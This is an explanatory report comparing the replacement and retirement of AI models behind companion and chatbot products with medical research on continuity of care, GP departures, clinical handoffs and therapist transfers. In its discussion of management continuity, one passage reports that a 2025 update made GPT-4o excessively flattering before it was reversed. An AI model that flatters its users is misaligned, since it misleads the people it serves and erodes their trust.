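# Replacing and Retiring AI Models as a Continuity of Care Problem for Users

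## What happens when an AI model is replaced, and what continuity of care means

Companies that offer AI assistants regularly replace the models inside them, which are the trained systems that produce the replies. A company can change the model behind a product such as ChatGPT, Character.AI or Replika while keeping the product's name, its look and the user's old conversations. Many users notice little more than a change of style. Others have spent months talking to the product as a confidant, friend or partner, and some of them describe the change as losing someone. Medical researchers have long studied a similar event, the change of doctor, nurse or therapist in the middle of a patient's care, under the name "continuity of care". AI systems are not clinicians, so findings about patients may or may not apply to chatbot users.

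One such user is Jane, the alias of a woman in her thirties who lives in the Middle East. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, she had spent five months with an AI boyfriend in ChatGPT, a relationship that grew out of a story she was writing with the chatbot. In an Al Jazeera interview retold in NDTV's *Woman Loses AI Boyfriend After ChatGPT's Latest Update*, she compared the change to coming home to find that "the furniture wasn't simply rearranged – it was shattered to pieces". Jane still had the app, but she missed GPT-4o, the model that had written her boyfriend's side of the conversation. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after protests, then retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, reported that fans of that model were also calling its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior.

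### What produces a companion's personality

Training sets a language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. In ordinary use they stay the same from one conversation to the next, so the model does not get to know a user the way a person would. The same model serves many users at once. Each time someone sends a message, the product assembles a longer text from several sources and gives it to the model, which computes a reply.

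The company, or whoever created the character, writes part of that text in advance as hidden instructions, which can include a name, a tone, a backstory and things to avoid. Software also inserts selected facts and passages from stored memory of earlier conversations, so that the reply can mention the user's sister or last week's job interview. Safety filters may block or alter what the user sends or what the model returns. Many products also have a router, which picks one of several models to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) presented GPT-5 as a single system that answers some questions quickly and spends longer on others. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to move an emotional conversation to a different model from the one the user picked.

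The Chinese technology outlet ifanr (爱范儿) gave much the same list of layers in *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* ("When an AI companion company dies," 2026), and added that a product update can change any of them without the user's knowledge. It also pointed out that a chat log shows what a character said but doesn't preserve how the character would answer the next message.

An AI companion's personality comes from its model, instructions and stored memories together. Two models given the same instructions and memories will play the character differently, as two actors do with the same part. A company can carry over what the user has told the companion to a new model, because it is stored as text. But much of the companion's manner, including its rhythm, its jokes and how it responds to bad news, comes from the model, and a company that switches models can only try to imitate it.

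### What survives each kind of change

In a version swap, a company replaces the model behind a product but keeps the product running. A model is retired when users can no longer access it. A company may also keep the model but remove a feature, or the company itself may close. Each of these changes affects the layers differently.

| Change | Model | Character settings | Chat history and memory | Filters and routing |
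|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version swap | New | Usually stay | Usually stay | May change |
| Retirement of a model in an app | Out of reach there | Usually stay, on another model | Usually stay | May change |
| Feature removal | May stay | Usually stay, with less available | Usually stay | Often tighter |
| Company closure | Lost, unless a buyer runs it | Lost, unless a buyer or the user saves them | Lost, unless a buyer or the user saves them | Lost |

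*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 30 real changes on 19 platforms, from February 2023 to May 2026, by what they altered. Eleven were withdrawals, in which the thing users had been talking to disappeared. Eight of these ended the whole service, as when the companion app Soulmate shut down. Four changes replaced the underlying model, and one removed a feature, when Replika ended erotic role-play in February 2023. Seven reduced how much users could chat or how much history they could keep, five narrowed what they could talk about, and two closed one route to the product, such as an iPhone app.

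Those counts are a poor guide to how often models change, because Do and colleagues included a change only if users lost all access or there was a documented negative reaction. A swap that nobody complained about publicly is not in the list. One of the four model changes is Character.AI's rollout of a model named PipSqueak 2. The characters kept their names and settings, but users found them repetitive, less conversational and inconsistent with their earlier personalities.

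Which category a change falls into depends on what the user takes the companion to be. The move from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was a version swap for someone who thinks of "ChatGPT" as the companion, but for Jane it was closer to a death. Similarly, Do and colleagues count the loss of GPT-4o as a withdrawal.

The same ambiguity appeared in China in July 2026, when at least two large platforms removed the characters users had built, on the day new national rules on humanlike AI services took effect. For the platforms, this meant removing a feature. 冷杉RECORD's *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (2026) ("My AI lover disappeared this summer") follows Cheng Yu, who runs a hotpot restaurant in Shandong and had a companion she called Ai Rui. In her last message she told him to wait for her to come home, and she received a notice that the character no longer existed. She could still open the old conversation, and at night she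 read it until she fell asleep. Other users copied years of chats, some more than a million characters long, and loaded them into programs on their own computers. Cheng Yu did not try this. Like some others, she thought that a companion who had "moved house" would not be the same one, even if he kept all the data and memories.

A company's failure puts every layer at risk, though a sale can preserve most of them. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) told users that the company would wind the platform down if no suitable bid arrived, and reminded them that they could export their data. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) reports that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid over $32 million for the brand, the apps and the AI models, and that adult users are to keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.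 The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The sale still needs court approval, with a hearing scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

### Fixed versions, moving names and the API

A company deprecates a model before retiring it. This means it announces the retirement while people can still use the model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, a page for developers who build on Claude models, sets out four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model gets no more updates. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and set a retirement date. Requests to a retired model fail. For example, Anthropic deprecated Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire it on 22 January 2027. Until then, apps that run on it work as before.

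Developers reach a model through an API, the interface that lets their own software send it requests, and each request names the model it wants. Some names refer to one fixed version. Others point to whatever version is newest, so that the model behind the name can change without any change in the developer's software. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces what this meant for GPT-4o. The name gpt-4o-2024-11-20 refers to a fixed snapshot from November 2024. The name chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version then running in ChatGPT. In March 2025 OpenAI wrote that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model. It had not done so when Wu was writing, and in February 2026 it removed the moving name. Developers can still call the GPT-4o of November 2024, but not the later one that ChatGPT users knew in the summer of 2025. (A name without a date does not always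 move. Anthropic's claude-opus-4-5 is simply a shorter name for one dated model.)

People who use a chat app have less control than developers do. A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. In June 2026, OpenAI made ChatGPT's default model chattier and better at giving advice but kept the name "GPT-5.5 Instant" (Mirchandani, 2026, *OpenAI just made GPT-5.5 Instant more fun to talk to*). ChatGPT offered no dated version for users who preferred the old tone.

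A company can also remove a model from its chat app but keep it available in the API. When OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, it said that nothing would change in the API for the time being. It did the same with o3 and GPT-4.5 later that year, according to its *Model Release Notes*. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI let business customers keep using GPT-4o until 3 April inside Custom GPTs, the tailored versions of ChatGPT that customers set up themselves.

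When ChatGPT drops a model that is still available through the API, users who stay in the app keep the memories ChatGPT has stored but lose the model. In principle, they could keep using a version of it through the API, but they would need a developer account and another program to chat in, and they would pay by use. They would also have to rebuild ChatGPT's hidden instructions and memory software by hand.

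### Three kinds of continuity

Medicine has terms for partial losses like these. By the turn of the century, doctors, nurses and psychiatrists were using "continuity" to mean different things, so three Canadian health research and policy bodies commissioned a review. The review, *Continuity of care* (Haggerty, Reid and colleagues, 2003), covered 583 documents from across the health professions. It defined continuity as the degree to which a patient experiences separate episodes of care as coherent, connected and consistent with their medical needs and personal circumstances, and it found three kinds of continuity in every discipline.

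Informational continuity means that the next carer has, and uses, what earlier carers learned. When a patient leaves hospital, the family doctor needs the discharge summary, the new list of medicines and notice of any test results still pending. For AI users, the equivalent is chat history and stored memory, which they can lose even when the model stays the same. In one case collected by Do and colleagues, the companion app Chai experimentally limited visible history to the last 14 days, and users objected, saying they returned to older conversations to continue them.

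AI may have an advantage over human carers in preserving knowledge about a person. Haggerty and colleagues observed that medical records mostly describe the illness, while knowledge of what a patient values and how they live tends to be held in the carer's memory, so it can be lost when the carer leaves. A chatbot's record can be word for word, but even a complete record helps only if the memory software selects the right passages and the new model uses them sensibly.

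Management continuity means that care follows a consistent plan when several carers share it. A person with diabetes may see a family doctor, a nurse and an eye specialist, whose treatment could easily conflict without such a plan. For an AI user, it means that models handle their situation consistently. Suppose someone recovering from an eating disorder has asked an assistant never to mention calories, and the old model reliably complied. The new model should too, as should any other model that a router sends even one message to. Usually there is no written plan, only a request somewhere in the history and a model that happened to respect it, so this continuity can break without anyone noticing until a model gives the wrong reply.

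However, consistency is not good in itself. The definition in Haggerty and colleagues also requires care to respond to changing needs. If a model has been handling someone badly, its successor should not do the same. In April 2025, for example, an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and OpenAI reversed it within days.

Relational continuity means that the patient keeps seeing the same carer over time, such as a family doctor of many years whom they call "my doctor". It also supports the other two kinds of continuity. *Investigating the impact of primary care networks on continuity of care*, a study of English general practice, cites evidence that an ongoing relationship makes it easier to share information and coordinate care, and that the trust it creates can help patients to disclose health problems. In AI use, the counterpart is keeping the same recognisable companion. Haggerty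 and colleagues insist that continuity belongs to the patient's experience, not to the organisation. By that standard, relational continuity has failed if the companion seems like a stranger to the user, even if the company has carried over the account, the name and every saved memory.

The comparison with medicine is imperfect in several ways. A doctor who leaves a practice can brief a successor about a difficult patient, but a company can move all its users to a new model overnight without any such briefing. Doctors leave because they age or move away, whereas Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones. It keeps the old parameters in storage and hopes to make past models publicly available again. Retiring a model is a business decision that a company can reverse, as OpenAI did in August 2025.

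The hardest question is whether the bond is worth preserving. Medical writers mostly treat a long relationship with one doctor as an asset. But Wu notes that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o, and under the Chinese rules of July 2026, companies must not induce emotional dependence. If some attachments to AI companions do harm, preserving them intact would preserve the harm too, and medical studies of continuity cannot show which attachments those are.

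Assessing a change means working out which kind of continuity it breaks, how much harm follows and who can reduce that harm. Who can reduce it depends largely on who controls each layer of the system. The company that owns the model decides when to retire it and how much warning to give. A developer who builds a companion on another company's API can choose a fixed version, write the instructions and manage the memory, but only until the model is retired. Users can usually export their conversations but control little else.

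## Studies of patients who keep or lose their doctor

Relational continuity is the easiest of the three kinds to measure, because insurance claims and national registers show which doctor a patient saw and when. Researchers have used these records to compare patients who nearly always see the same doctor with patients who see many. More recently, they have followed patients whose doctor retired or left. Those patients did not choose the change, so their situation is closer to that of the ChatGPT users who lost GPT-4o.

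### Measuring continuity

Many of these studies use the Usual Provider of Care index, or UPC. It is the number of visits to the patient's usual doctor (n) divided by all the patient's visits in the same period (N):

UPC = n / N

A Usual Provider of Care (UPC) index of 1 means that the patient saw only the usual doctor. Suppose a woman with diabetes makes ten visits in a year, eight to Dr Amin, her general practitioner (GP) for twenty years, and one each to two other doctors. Her UPC is 8/10, or 0.8. Then Dr Amin retires. The next year the patient makes four visits to Dr Berg and three each to two of Dr Berg's colleagues, and her UPC falls to 0.4. A year later she sees Dr Berg at eight visits out of ten, and her UPC returns to 0.8, even though she has lost her GP of twenty years.

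The score may not even dip when the doctor changes. In *Continuity and breaches in GP care and their associations with mortality*, Pahlavanyali, Hetlevik and colleagues (2024) defined the usual doctor as whichever GP was responsible for the patient at the time of each visit. By that definition, if Dr Berg had taken over Dr Amin's patients at once and seen this woman eight times in the first year, her score would have stayed at 0.8 throughout. The same problem arises with AI. If ChatGPT counts as the provider, someone who confides only in ChatGPT has a UPC of 1 through every change of model. But if each model counts as a separate provider, the old model's share of new conversations drops to zero on the day OpenAI retires it.

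Another common measure, the Bice–Boxerman index, also reflects how widely the visits are spread among doctors. It is (Σnᵢ² − N) / (N(N − 1)), where nᵢ is the number of visits to each doctor and N is the total number of visits. In the example, it falls from 0.62 to 0.27 in the year after Dr Amin retires. Leleu and Minvielle (2013), in *Relationship between Longitudinal Continuity of Primary Care and Likelihood of Death*, preferred it because, unlike UPC, it does not depend mathematically on the total number of visits, which is higher for sick people.

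Neither index measures whether the patient trusts the doctor or whether the doctor remembers the patient. Pahlavanyali and colleagues describe UPC as a proxy for personal continuity, not a direct measure. *Personal GP continuity improves healthcare outcomes in primary care populations* (Engström, André and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which patients needed eight consultations with the same GP to have an even chance of feeling that the relationship was deep. A patient who sees only one GP, twice a year, scores a perfect 1 from the start but would need four years to reach eight consultations.

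### Continuity and mortality

Engström and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of ordinary GP patients in nine countries. Four of the studies, with a total of 5,638,305 patients, looked at deaths. The reviewers concluded that higher continuity with a GP probably lowers premature mortality and hospital admissions by 10 to 15% each, and emergency department visits by 10 to 20%. They rated the certainty of all three findings as moderate, one step below high, because of the risk of confounding.

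The 10 to 15% is a judgment, because the studies measured continuity in too many different ways to pool their results. About four-fifths of the patients come from one study, *Continuity in general practice as predictor of mortality* (Sandvik, Hetlevik and colleagues, 2021), which covered 4,552,978 Norwegians and measured continuity as the number of years each person had been with their named GP. People who had been with their GP for two to three years had 8% lower odds of dying than those who had been with theirs for one year (an odds ratio of 0.92). The odds fell further with each longer period, and were 25% lower after more than 15 years (0.75).

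We would expect a steady gradient like this if long relationships protect patients. Other studies fit that idea less well. *Continuity of care and mortality in patients with type 2 diabetes* (Mellanen, Kauppila and colleagues, 2025) followed 11,020 people aged 60 or over in the Finnish city of Vantaa. Unlike most studies in this field, it included patients with few appointments. It found that seeing a GP at all made far more difference than always seeing the same one. People who never saw a GP during the follow-up died at about two and a half times the rate of the general population of the same age and sex. Among those who went at least twice, the quarter with the highest continuity died at 1.21 times the general population's rate, and the middle half died at about the same rate or a slightly lower one.

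In an Australian study of older people, *Primary Health Care Services and Continuity of Care*, patients who saw a GP they already knew had a 20% lower risk of an unplanned hospital stay over six months than patients who saw a new one. The risk was only 7% lower for those who saw their usual GP. If the relationship itself reduced the risk, patients who saw their usual GP should have had the larger reduction. One possible explanation is that frailer people are more likely to stay with their usual doctor.

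Chan, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of continuity of care on health outcomes among patients with diabetes*, reviewed 42 studies of patients with diabetes or high blood pressure. Six of the seven studies that measured mortality found fewer deaths with higher continuity, but only two of 13 found better blood pressure, and six of 12 found better control of blood sugar. A family doctor would be expected to prevent deaths by improving blood pressure and blood sugar, so either continuity reduces deaths in some other way or the patients with high continuity were healthier to begin with.

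### Why loyal patients may differ anyway

Sicker patients see more doctors. When a man with worsening heart failure sees his GP, then a locum, then the out-of-hours service, his illness lowers his UPC and also raises his risk of death. Pahlavanyali and colleagues found signs of this in Norway. Among patients who had kept the same GP, those who made at least a fifth of their visits to out-of-hours services died at more than twice the rate of those who hardly used them. Patients who often saw other GPs in normal hours had a mortality only about 12% higher than those who rarely did. Both groups had breaks in continuity, but the researchers accept that the out-of-hours figure may partly reflect more serious disease.

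To have had the same GP for 15 years, a patient must have lived that long, stayed in the area and had no strong reason to change doctors. Such patients probably differ from newcomers in health, money and how settled their lives are. Researchers adjust for age and known diagnoses, but registers often don't record other factors, such as smoking. Good continuity may also be a sign of a well-staffed practice, which would help its patients even if they saw a different doctor each time.

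Dying may itself reduce continuity, because people near death see whoever is available. Leleu and Minvielle tested for this in French insurance records on 325,742 patients. A rise of 0.1 in the Bice–Boxerman continuity index was associated with a 4% lower risk of death. The figure was still 4% when they used continuity scores from a year earlier, and 2% when they used scores from two years earlier. So the link remains with earlier scores, but some of it may come from reduced continuity in the last months of life.

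A randomised trial would settle much of this. Leleu and Minvielle mention two, in which better continuity led to fewer hospital admissions and more satisfied patients, but neither measured mortality.

### When the doctor leaves

A doctor's retirement does not depend on how ill any one patient is, so studies of departures avoid part of the problem.

The largest American studies use Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. Adrienne Sabety, Anupam Jena and Michael Barnett compared 169,870 patients whose primary care doctor had stopped practising with 189,600 whose doctor had stayed. They measured how each group's use of care changed over time, so that fixed differences between the groups cancelled out. According to I.M. Matters' *Losing a primary care physician led to more use of specialty* (2020), patients made 18.4% fewer primary care visits in the year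 after losing their doctor, but 6.2% more visits to specialists, 17.8% more to urgent care and 3.1% more to emergency departments. The shift was still there after two years, and it was largest for patients whose doctor had worked alone. The researchers did not know why each doctor had left, and warned that the reason might be related to how patients fared.

A later paper, *The value of relationships in healthcare* (Sabety, 2023), looked at patients who lost a long-standing doctor. Mortality and emergency visits each rose by 4%, and hospital admissions by 3%. The increases were larger for patients who had been with their doctor longer. Lisa Rosenbaum's essay *Immeasurable Excellence* (2025) traces the work to Sabety's grandmother, who was distressed at losing her doctor even though she saw her specialists more often afterwards. Patients in the study also saw specialists more often after losing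 their doctor, but their health still suffered.

The 4% is well below the 10 to 15% in the review by Engström and colleagues. The 4% is the effect in the first year after a single break, while the 10 to 15% compares high with low continuity in general. Still, we would expect the first figure to be smaller if healthier patients account for part of the second.

US veterans who lost their primary care provider were less satisfied with their care than other patients, but the quality of their care was similar. In the clinics of the Veterans Health Administration, 9% of patients lost their provider between 2010 and 2012. Researchers used a satisfaction survey of 326,374 patients and a separate quality audit of 184,501. Of the patients whose provider had left, 68.2% rated their personal physician positively, compared with 74.6% of the others. Patients who had lost their provider also reported longer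 waits for care. On 11 measures of clinical quality, the only clear difference was in blood pressure, which was under control for 78.7% of patients whose provider had left and 80.4% of the rest. The effects were stronger for patients who had seen more of the departed provider.

The veterans' results suggest that quality tests alone are not enough to judge a model change. Patients were less happy with their doctor, but standard measures of their treatment barely differed. The reverse can also happen, when people are content with a successor who misses something.

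In *The Effects of Resigning GPs on Patient Healthcare Utilization*, Monsees and Westphal (2025) followed 383,502 patients of 7,376 departing GPs in Germany, comparing those whose GP had already left with those whose GP would leave later. Almost 70% saw a new GP in the next quarter, but the chance of visiting any GP in a given quarter stayed about 5% lower for years. Emergency hospital stays rose by about 6% in the first year. Hospital stays that good outpatient care could have prevented rose by 16%, from a base of only 0.3% of patients per quarter, and returned to normal after about a year and a half. New GPs ordered fewer blood tests, and over time doctors recorded fewer new cases of several chronic diseases, which Monsees and Westphal interpret as missed diagnoses.

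They found no rise in mortality. But their main sample includes only people the insurer covered continuously from 2010 to 2019, which excludes anyone who died in those years, so the study is better evidence on visits and hospital stays than on deaths. The patients were also younger than Sabety's, with an average age of 52 at the start.

The clearest null result comes from Sweden. *Left by a Trusted Physician and Colleague* (Ellegård, Kjellsson and Monsees, 2025) studied 21,737 patients in the south of the country after 323 GPs had left their practices. The departing doctor had handled about three-quarters of these patients' GP visits over three years. The researchers compared them with patients at practices where nobody had left, and with patients at the same practice who had never met the departing GP. The second comparison matters because a departure also leaves a practice short-staffed,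 which affects everyone registered there. The researchers found only small changes in the use of care, which they attributed mainly to the extra workload. Losing one's own doctor made almost no difference to use of care, even for patients with high continuity beforehand.

Swedish patients stay registered with a group practice when a GP leaves, so they do not have to search for a new doctor. The remaining doctors can open their records, and most patients have already seen another doctor. In Germany, where just over half of GPs work in their own practices, a departure often closes the practice. This suggests that much of the damage comes from the disruption around a departure, and that a well-run organisation can prevent a lot of it.

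In a Norwegian study with similar results, Pahlavanyali and colleagues compared 121,118 chronically ill patients who had kept their GP from 2013 to 2016 with 61,129 who had changed. Over the next two years, 6.9% of those who had kept their GP died, compared with 7.0% of those who had changed. The researchers suggest that the new GP's access to the records and clear responsibility for the patient made up for the lost relationship, but their data cannot confirm this. Norwegians may change GP twice a year, so some of these patients had left by choice, perhaps because they were unhappy with their GP. The study also included only people who were alive at the end of 2016, so it missed any who died soon after changing GP before then.

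In organisational terms, a version swap looks more like a doctor's departure in Sweden than in Germany, since the user's history usually stays in place and a successor is available at once. But Ellegård and colleagues think the habit of seeing several doctors also helps to make a departure unremarkable, and a person who has talked to one AI companion every night for a year has not developed that habit.

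Some AI changes resemble a doctor leaving a patient's insurance network. The doctor may still work nearby, but the patient can no longer see them through the plan, much as GPT-4o stayed in OpenAI's API after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. Staiger studied patients who lost a doctor this way in Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes. Monsees and Westphal report that Staiger found a 5.8% fall in the chance of a primary care visit and no effect on hospital stays among these patients as a whole.

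When an app closes, its users are more like patients who lose their doctor and find no other. Canadian researchers studied 12.7 million residents of Ontario, 1.2 million of whom had no primary care doctor. According to ACHI's *Arkansas Healthcare Workforce*, the odds of death were 80% higher in the first two years without a doctor than among people who had one. That is far above the figures for patients who got a replacement, although people who cannot find a doctor may well be worse off in other ways. Few users of a failed companion app are left without a replacement, since they can open another the same evening, though they may not want to.

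Changing doctors can also help patients. Ellegård and colleagues cite studies from Denmark and the United States in which patients whose doctor left were diagnosed with cancer or chronic disease sooner, because someone new examined them. There is also evidence that some departing doctors make an extra effort before they leave.

### How a long relationship might help

Engström and colleagues describe several mechanisms by which seeing the same doctor could improve health. None of the mortality studies tested these mechanisms directly, and not all of the mechanisms apply to AI.

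The most obvious benefit of keeping the same doctor is accumulated knowledge. A GP who has seen a patient many times knows how that person normally looks and behaves, and can tell when something is off. An AI product's stored history can serve the same purpose and carry over when the model is replaced, but the new model may interpret it differently. For example, the old model might have treated three short, flat messages in a row as a sign that this user was in trouble, while the new one might just answer them briefly. If a user has switched memory off, the product accumulates no knowledge of them.

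Trust works mostly within the patient, so users can develop it with a chatbot too. In medicine it grows with repeated contact. In interviews for *Drivers of Veterans’ Healthcare Choices and Experiences*, one group of American veterans complained that a "constant rotation" of providers made relationships hard to build, and one of them counted about 12 primary care providers in two years. For AI users, some of that trust is practical knowledge of a particular model, such as which questions it tends to get wrong. This knowledge may be out of date after the model is replaced. A patient knows when a doctor is new, but a chatbot's unchanged name and design encourage the user to keep relying on what they learned about the old model.

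Patients find it easier to disclose embarrassing or frightening things to a doctor they trust. The same could be true of AI companions, and a user who has just lost one may tell its successor less, leaving it with less information to draw on. The German patients who went on seeing their GP less often may have held back similarly, though Monsees and Westphal give more weight to the new doctors' crowded practices. People may also open up to a chatbot quickly because it is not a person. If so, disclosure depends less on a long history than it does in a clinic, and replacing a model would reduce it less.

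Patients who know their doctor are more likely to take the medicines the doctor prescribes. Familiarity with an AI companion could similarly make a user more likely to go to a clinic or keep up an exercise plan when the companion suggests it. This helps only if the advice is good. A general chatbot lacks a GP's training and licence, so familiarity could also make users more likely to follow bad suggestions.

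Engström and colleagues report that GPs come to feel more responsibility and empathy for patients they see repeatedly. This mechanism has no real counterpart in language models. A model's parameters stay the same, so it has no stronger commitment to a user after two years than after two minutes. Stored memories can make its replies more personal, but they don't give anyone a reason to check on a user who has stopped writing, unless the company builds the product to do that.

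Long relationships also have a drawback. Engström and colleagues note that a GP who feels for a patient may avoid difficult subjects and so delay a diagnosis. An AI companion that has agreed with a user for a year may pose a similar risk, particularly if its stored memories record only the user's side of a quarrel. A new model might catch a problem that the old one had let pass, as the new doctors did in Denmark, or it might read the same memories and keep agreeing with the user.

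A GP also does much that a chatbot cannot, such as taking blood, listening to a heart and prescribing drugs. Missed tests and late diagnoses probably account for some of the harm after a doctor leaves, and retiring a model does not cause these. Sabety's 4% is therefore not a valid estimate of what happens to chatbot users. The findings on trust, satisfaction and people's willingness to seek help again apply best to them.

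### Every user on the same day

Doctors leave one at a time. About 15% of Norwegians change GP in a given year, and these changes are spread across thousands of practices and throughout the year. When a company retires a model from an app, everyone still using it there loses it at once or within a few days.

In one study, German GPs who took on a departed colleague's patients ended up with about 7% more patients from the insurer studied, and presumably had less time for each. An AI company can add computing capacity when it replaces a model, so users need not get less computing time than before.

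In other respects, replacing a model is worse than losing a doctor, because it affects far more people at once. Suppose one person in a thousand needs urgent help after losing a trusted confidant. A departing GP with 2,000 patients would leave behind two such people, and colleagues who know them might notice. A model with a million regular users would leave behind a thousand on the same day, in many countries, and no one at the company may know who they are. New doctors also differ from one another, so a weakness in one affects only that doctor's patients, whereas a new model that responds badly to people with eating disorders can do so with all of them from the first day. Hospitals hand off one patient or one ward at a time, and therapists usually transfer clients individually, so neither has had to plan for a change on this scale.

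The timing also makes the effects harder to study. Sabety could compare patients whose doctor had left with patients whose doctor had stayed. Monsees and Westphal relied on some doctors leaving earlier than others. If everyone loses a model on the same date, researchers have no such comparison, and they cannot easily tell whether a rise in distress that week had another cause, such as a frightening news story. A company could make a comparison possible by retiring a model in stages and assigning users to dates at random. It could then also stop if the first group fared badly.

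## Studies of handoffs between clinicians and transfers between therapists

Patients in Sweden saw less disruption than patients in Germany after their doctor left, perhaps because a colleague with access to their records could take over at once. Hospitals are a good place to study such takeovers because the doctors on a ward change every day. *Implementation of a standardized handoff system (I-PASS)* describes a handoff as the transfer of both information and responsibility for a patient from one professional to another. In psychotherapy, a slower kind of handoff happens when a therapist leaves partway through treatment and the client continues with someone else. These transfers resemble losing an AI companion more than shift changes do, because therapy depends heavily on the relationship.

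### How handoffs fail

Suppose a girl is in hospital with pneumonia. Her day doctor knows that she is allergic to penicillin, that a blood result is due at nine in the evening, and that during her last chest infection she went from stable to very ill within an hour. At six, a night doctor takes over. The day doctor might forget to mention the allergy. She might correctly describe the girl as stable but leave out how quickly she got worse last time. Each doctor might assume the other will check the blood result. If the day doctor has gone home and left only a printed sheet, the night doctor can't ask her what "keep an eye on this one" means.

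According to *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, night shifts are especially risky because the doctor on duty has more patients, doesn't know most of them and has less supervision. When a company replaces an AI model, the new one starts out in much the same position with every user.

Papers on handoffs often quote alarming figures that measure different things. The same *Secondary analysis* attributes 80% of serious medical errors to poor handoffs. *Improving Patient Handoffs and Transitions in Care Among Residents* links them to nearly 67% of communication errors. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, say that communication failures of all kinds, a much broader category than handoffs, contribute to two in three of the most serious events that hospitals report to their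 US accreditor. Studies that counted errors before and after a hospital changed its handoffs are more useful.

### The I-PASS study

Starmer's group ran the best-known study of this kind. They trained residents, who are doctors in specialist training, to cover five items at every handoff:

- **I, illness severity:** how sick the patient is.
- **P, patient summary:** why the patient came in, what has happened since and the current plan.
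- **A, action list:** what still needs doing.
- **S, situation awareness and contingency planning:** what could go wrong, and what to do if it does.
- **S, synthesis by receiver:** the next doctor repeats the main points back, so that both can catch mistakes.

For the girl with pneumonia, the contingency plan might be to call intensive care immediately if she needs more oxygen, because last time she got worse within an hour.

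The study took place on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. At each hospital, researchers counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing I-PASS, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. The hospitals started in three waves. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23%. Preventable adverse events, meaning errors that harmed a patient, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, a drop of 30%. Handoffs still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

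The study had no separate control group, so something else might have improved care over the same period. But unpreventable harm hardly changed, which suggests that the patients had not become easier to treat. The nurses who collected the incidents knew whether I-PASS was in use, although the doctors who classified the incidents did not.

Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors fell significantly at only six. At one hospital the rate dropped from 54.0 to 29.8 per 100 admissions, and without it the overall fall would be about 17%. Medication errors, which made up about half the total at the start, did not fall significantly. The hospitals introduced the checklist together with workshops, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so the study can't show which part mattered most.

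Later studies have found it easier to improve handoffs than to show that patients benefit. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, analysed 705 handoffs. Eight of nine quality measures were better 18 months after the training, but there was no significant difference in clinical outcomes such as readmissions. *Evaluating the Quality of Patient Handoff Communication in the Department of Medicine* reports that doctors at a hospital in Sudan mentioned illness severity in 22% of handoffs before training and in just over two-thirds afterwards. The audit did not measure patient outcomes. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* cites research showing lasting safety gains in a range of settings, but questions whether more experienced doctors will keep using the method.

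Staff also stop following the checklist. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* describes this as its most evident limitation, and cites a study in which a structured electronic form raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. An AI company could easily have software fill in the same five headings for every user, but it would be harder to make sure the entries are correct.

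### Deaths around the monthly change of doctors

Residents in American teaching hospitals also move between wards at the end of each rotation, typically every month. This resembles replacing a model more closely than a shift change does, because the previous doctor does not come back the next morning.

Denson, Jensen and colleagues (2016), in *Association between end-of-rotation resident transition in care and mortality among hospitalized patients*, examined 230,701 discharges from ten hospitals for US veterans. They compared patients whose doctors had changed during their stay with all other patients. Deaths in hospital were significantly more common when the intern, a first-year resident, had changed, with or without a change of senior resident, but not when only the senior resident had changed. Deaths within 30 and 90 days were more common whether the intern, the senior resident or both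 had changed. The link with hospital deaths was stronger after new limits on residents' working hours took effect in 2011. The odds of dying in hospital were then 11% higher for patients who had changed intern only, and 17% higher for those who had changed both doctors.

However, a patient who stays in hospital for ten days is about five times as likely to be there on changeover day as one who stays for two, and people with long stays tend to be sicker. The researchers adjusted for length of stay and other illnesses, but that may not remove the whole difference in how sick the patients were. They also compared patients admitted in the two days before a changeover with patients admitted on the same two days two weeks later. This time they found no significant difference in mortality. The second comparison is fairer, but it includes far fewer patients and could miss a small effect.

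If monthly resident changeovers do cause deaths, nobody has shown how. In the American Thoracic Society's *Monthly resident handoff of patients may increase risk of dying* (2016), Denson speculated that a new doctor who doesn't know everything relevant about a patient might make mistakes with medication or discharge, but added, "We don't know the root cause of this." 2 Minute Medicine's *End of rotation resident handoffs associated with slightly higher patient mortality* concluded that it remains unclear whether monthly changeovers are any worse than ordinary shift changes.

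### When a therapist leaves

Psychotherapy researchers can measure the relationship directly by asking clients and therapists to rate the working alliance, which combines agreement about the goals and tasks of therapy with trust between the two people. *An understudied species* (Zimmermann, 2019) reports on 124 patients at a German university clinic who changed therapist during cognitive behavioural therapy, for example because a trainee had finished training. Patients and therapists rated the alliance after every session on a scale from −3 to +3.

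Patients' ratings fell by an average of 0.42 points between the last session with the old therapist and the first with the new one, and took about three sessions to recover. Therapists' ratings fell by 0.55 points and took about five sessions to recover, but the ratings before and after the transfer came from different therapists. Symptoms did not get significantly worse on average. Over the five sessions after the transfer, they tended to improve in 72 patients and worsen in 52.

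Patients also rated their initial alliance with the second therapist slightly higher than they had with the first, so some trust in therapy may have carried over. How long they had been with the first therapist made no difference to how the new alliance developed. Sabety, by contrast, found more harm among patients who had been with their doctor longer.

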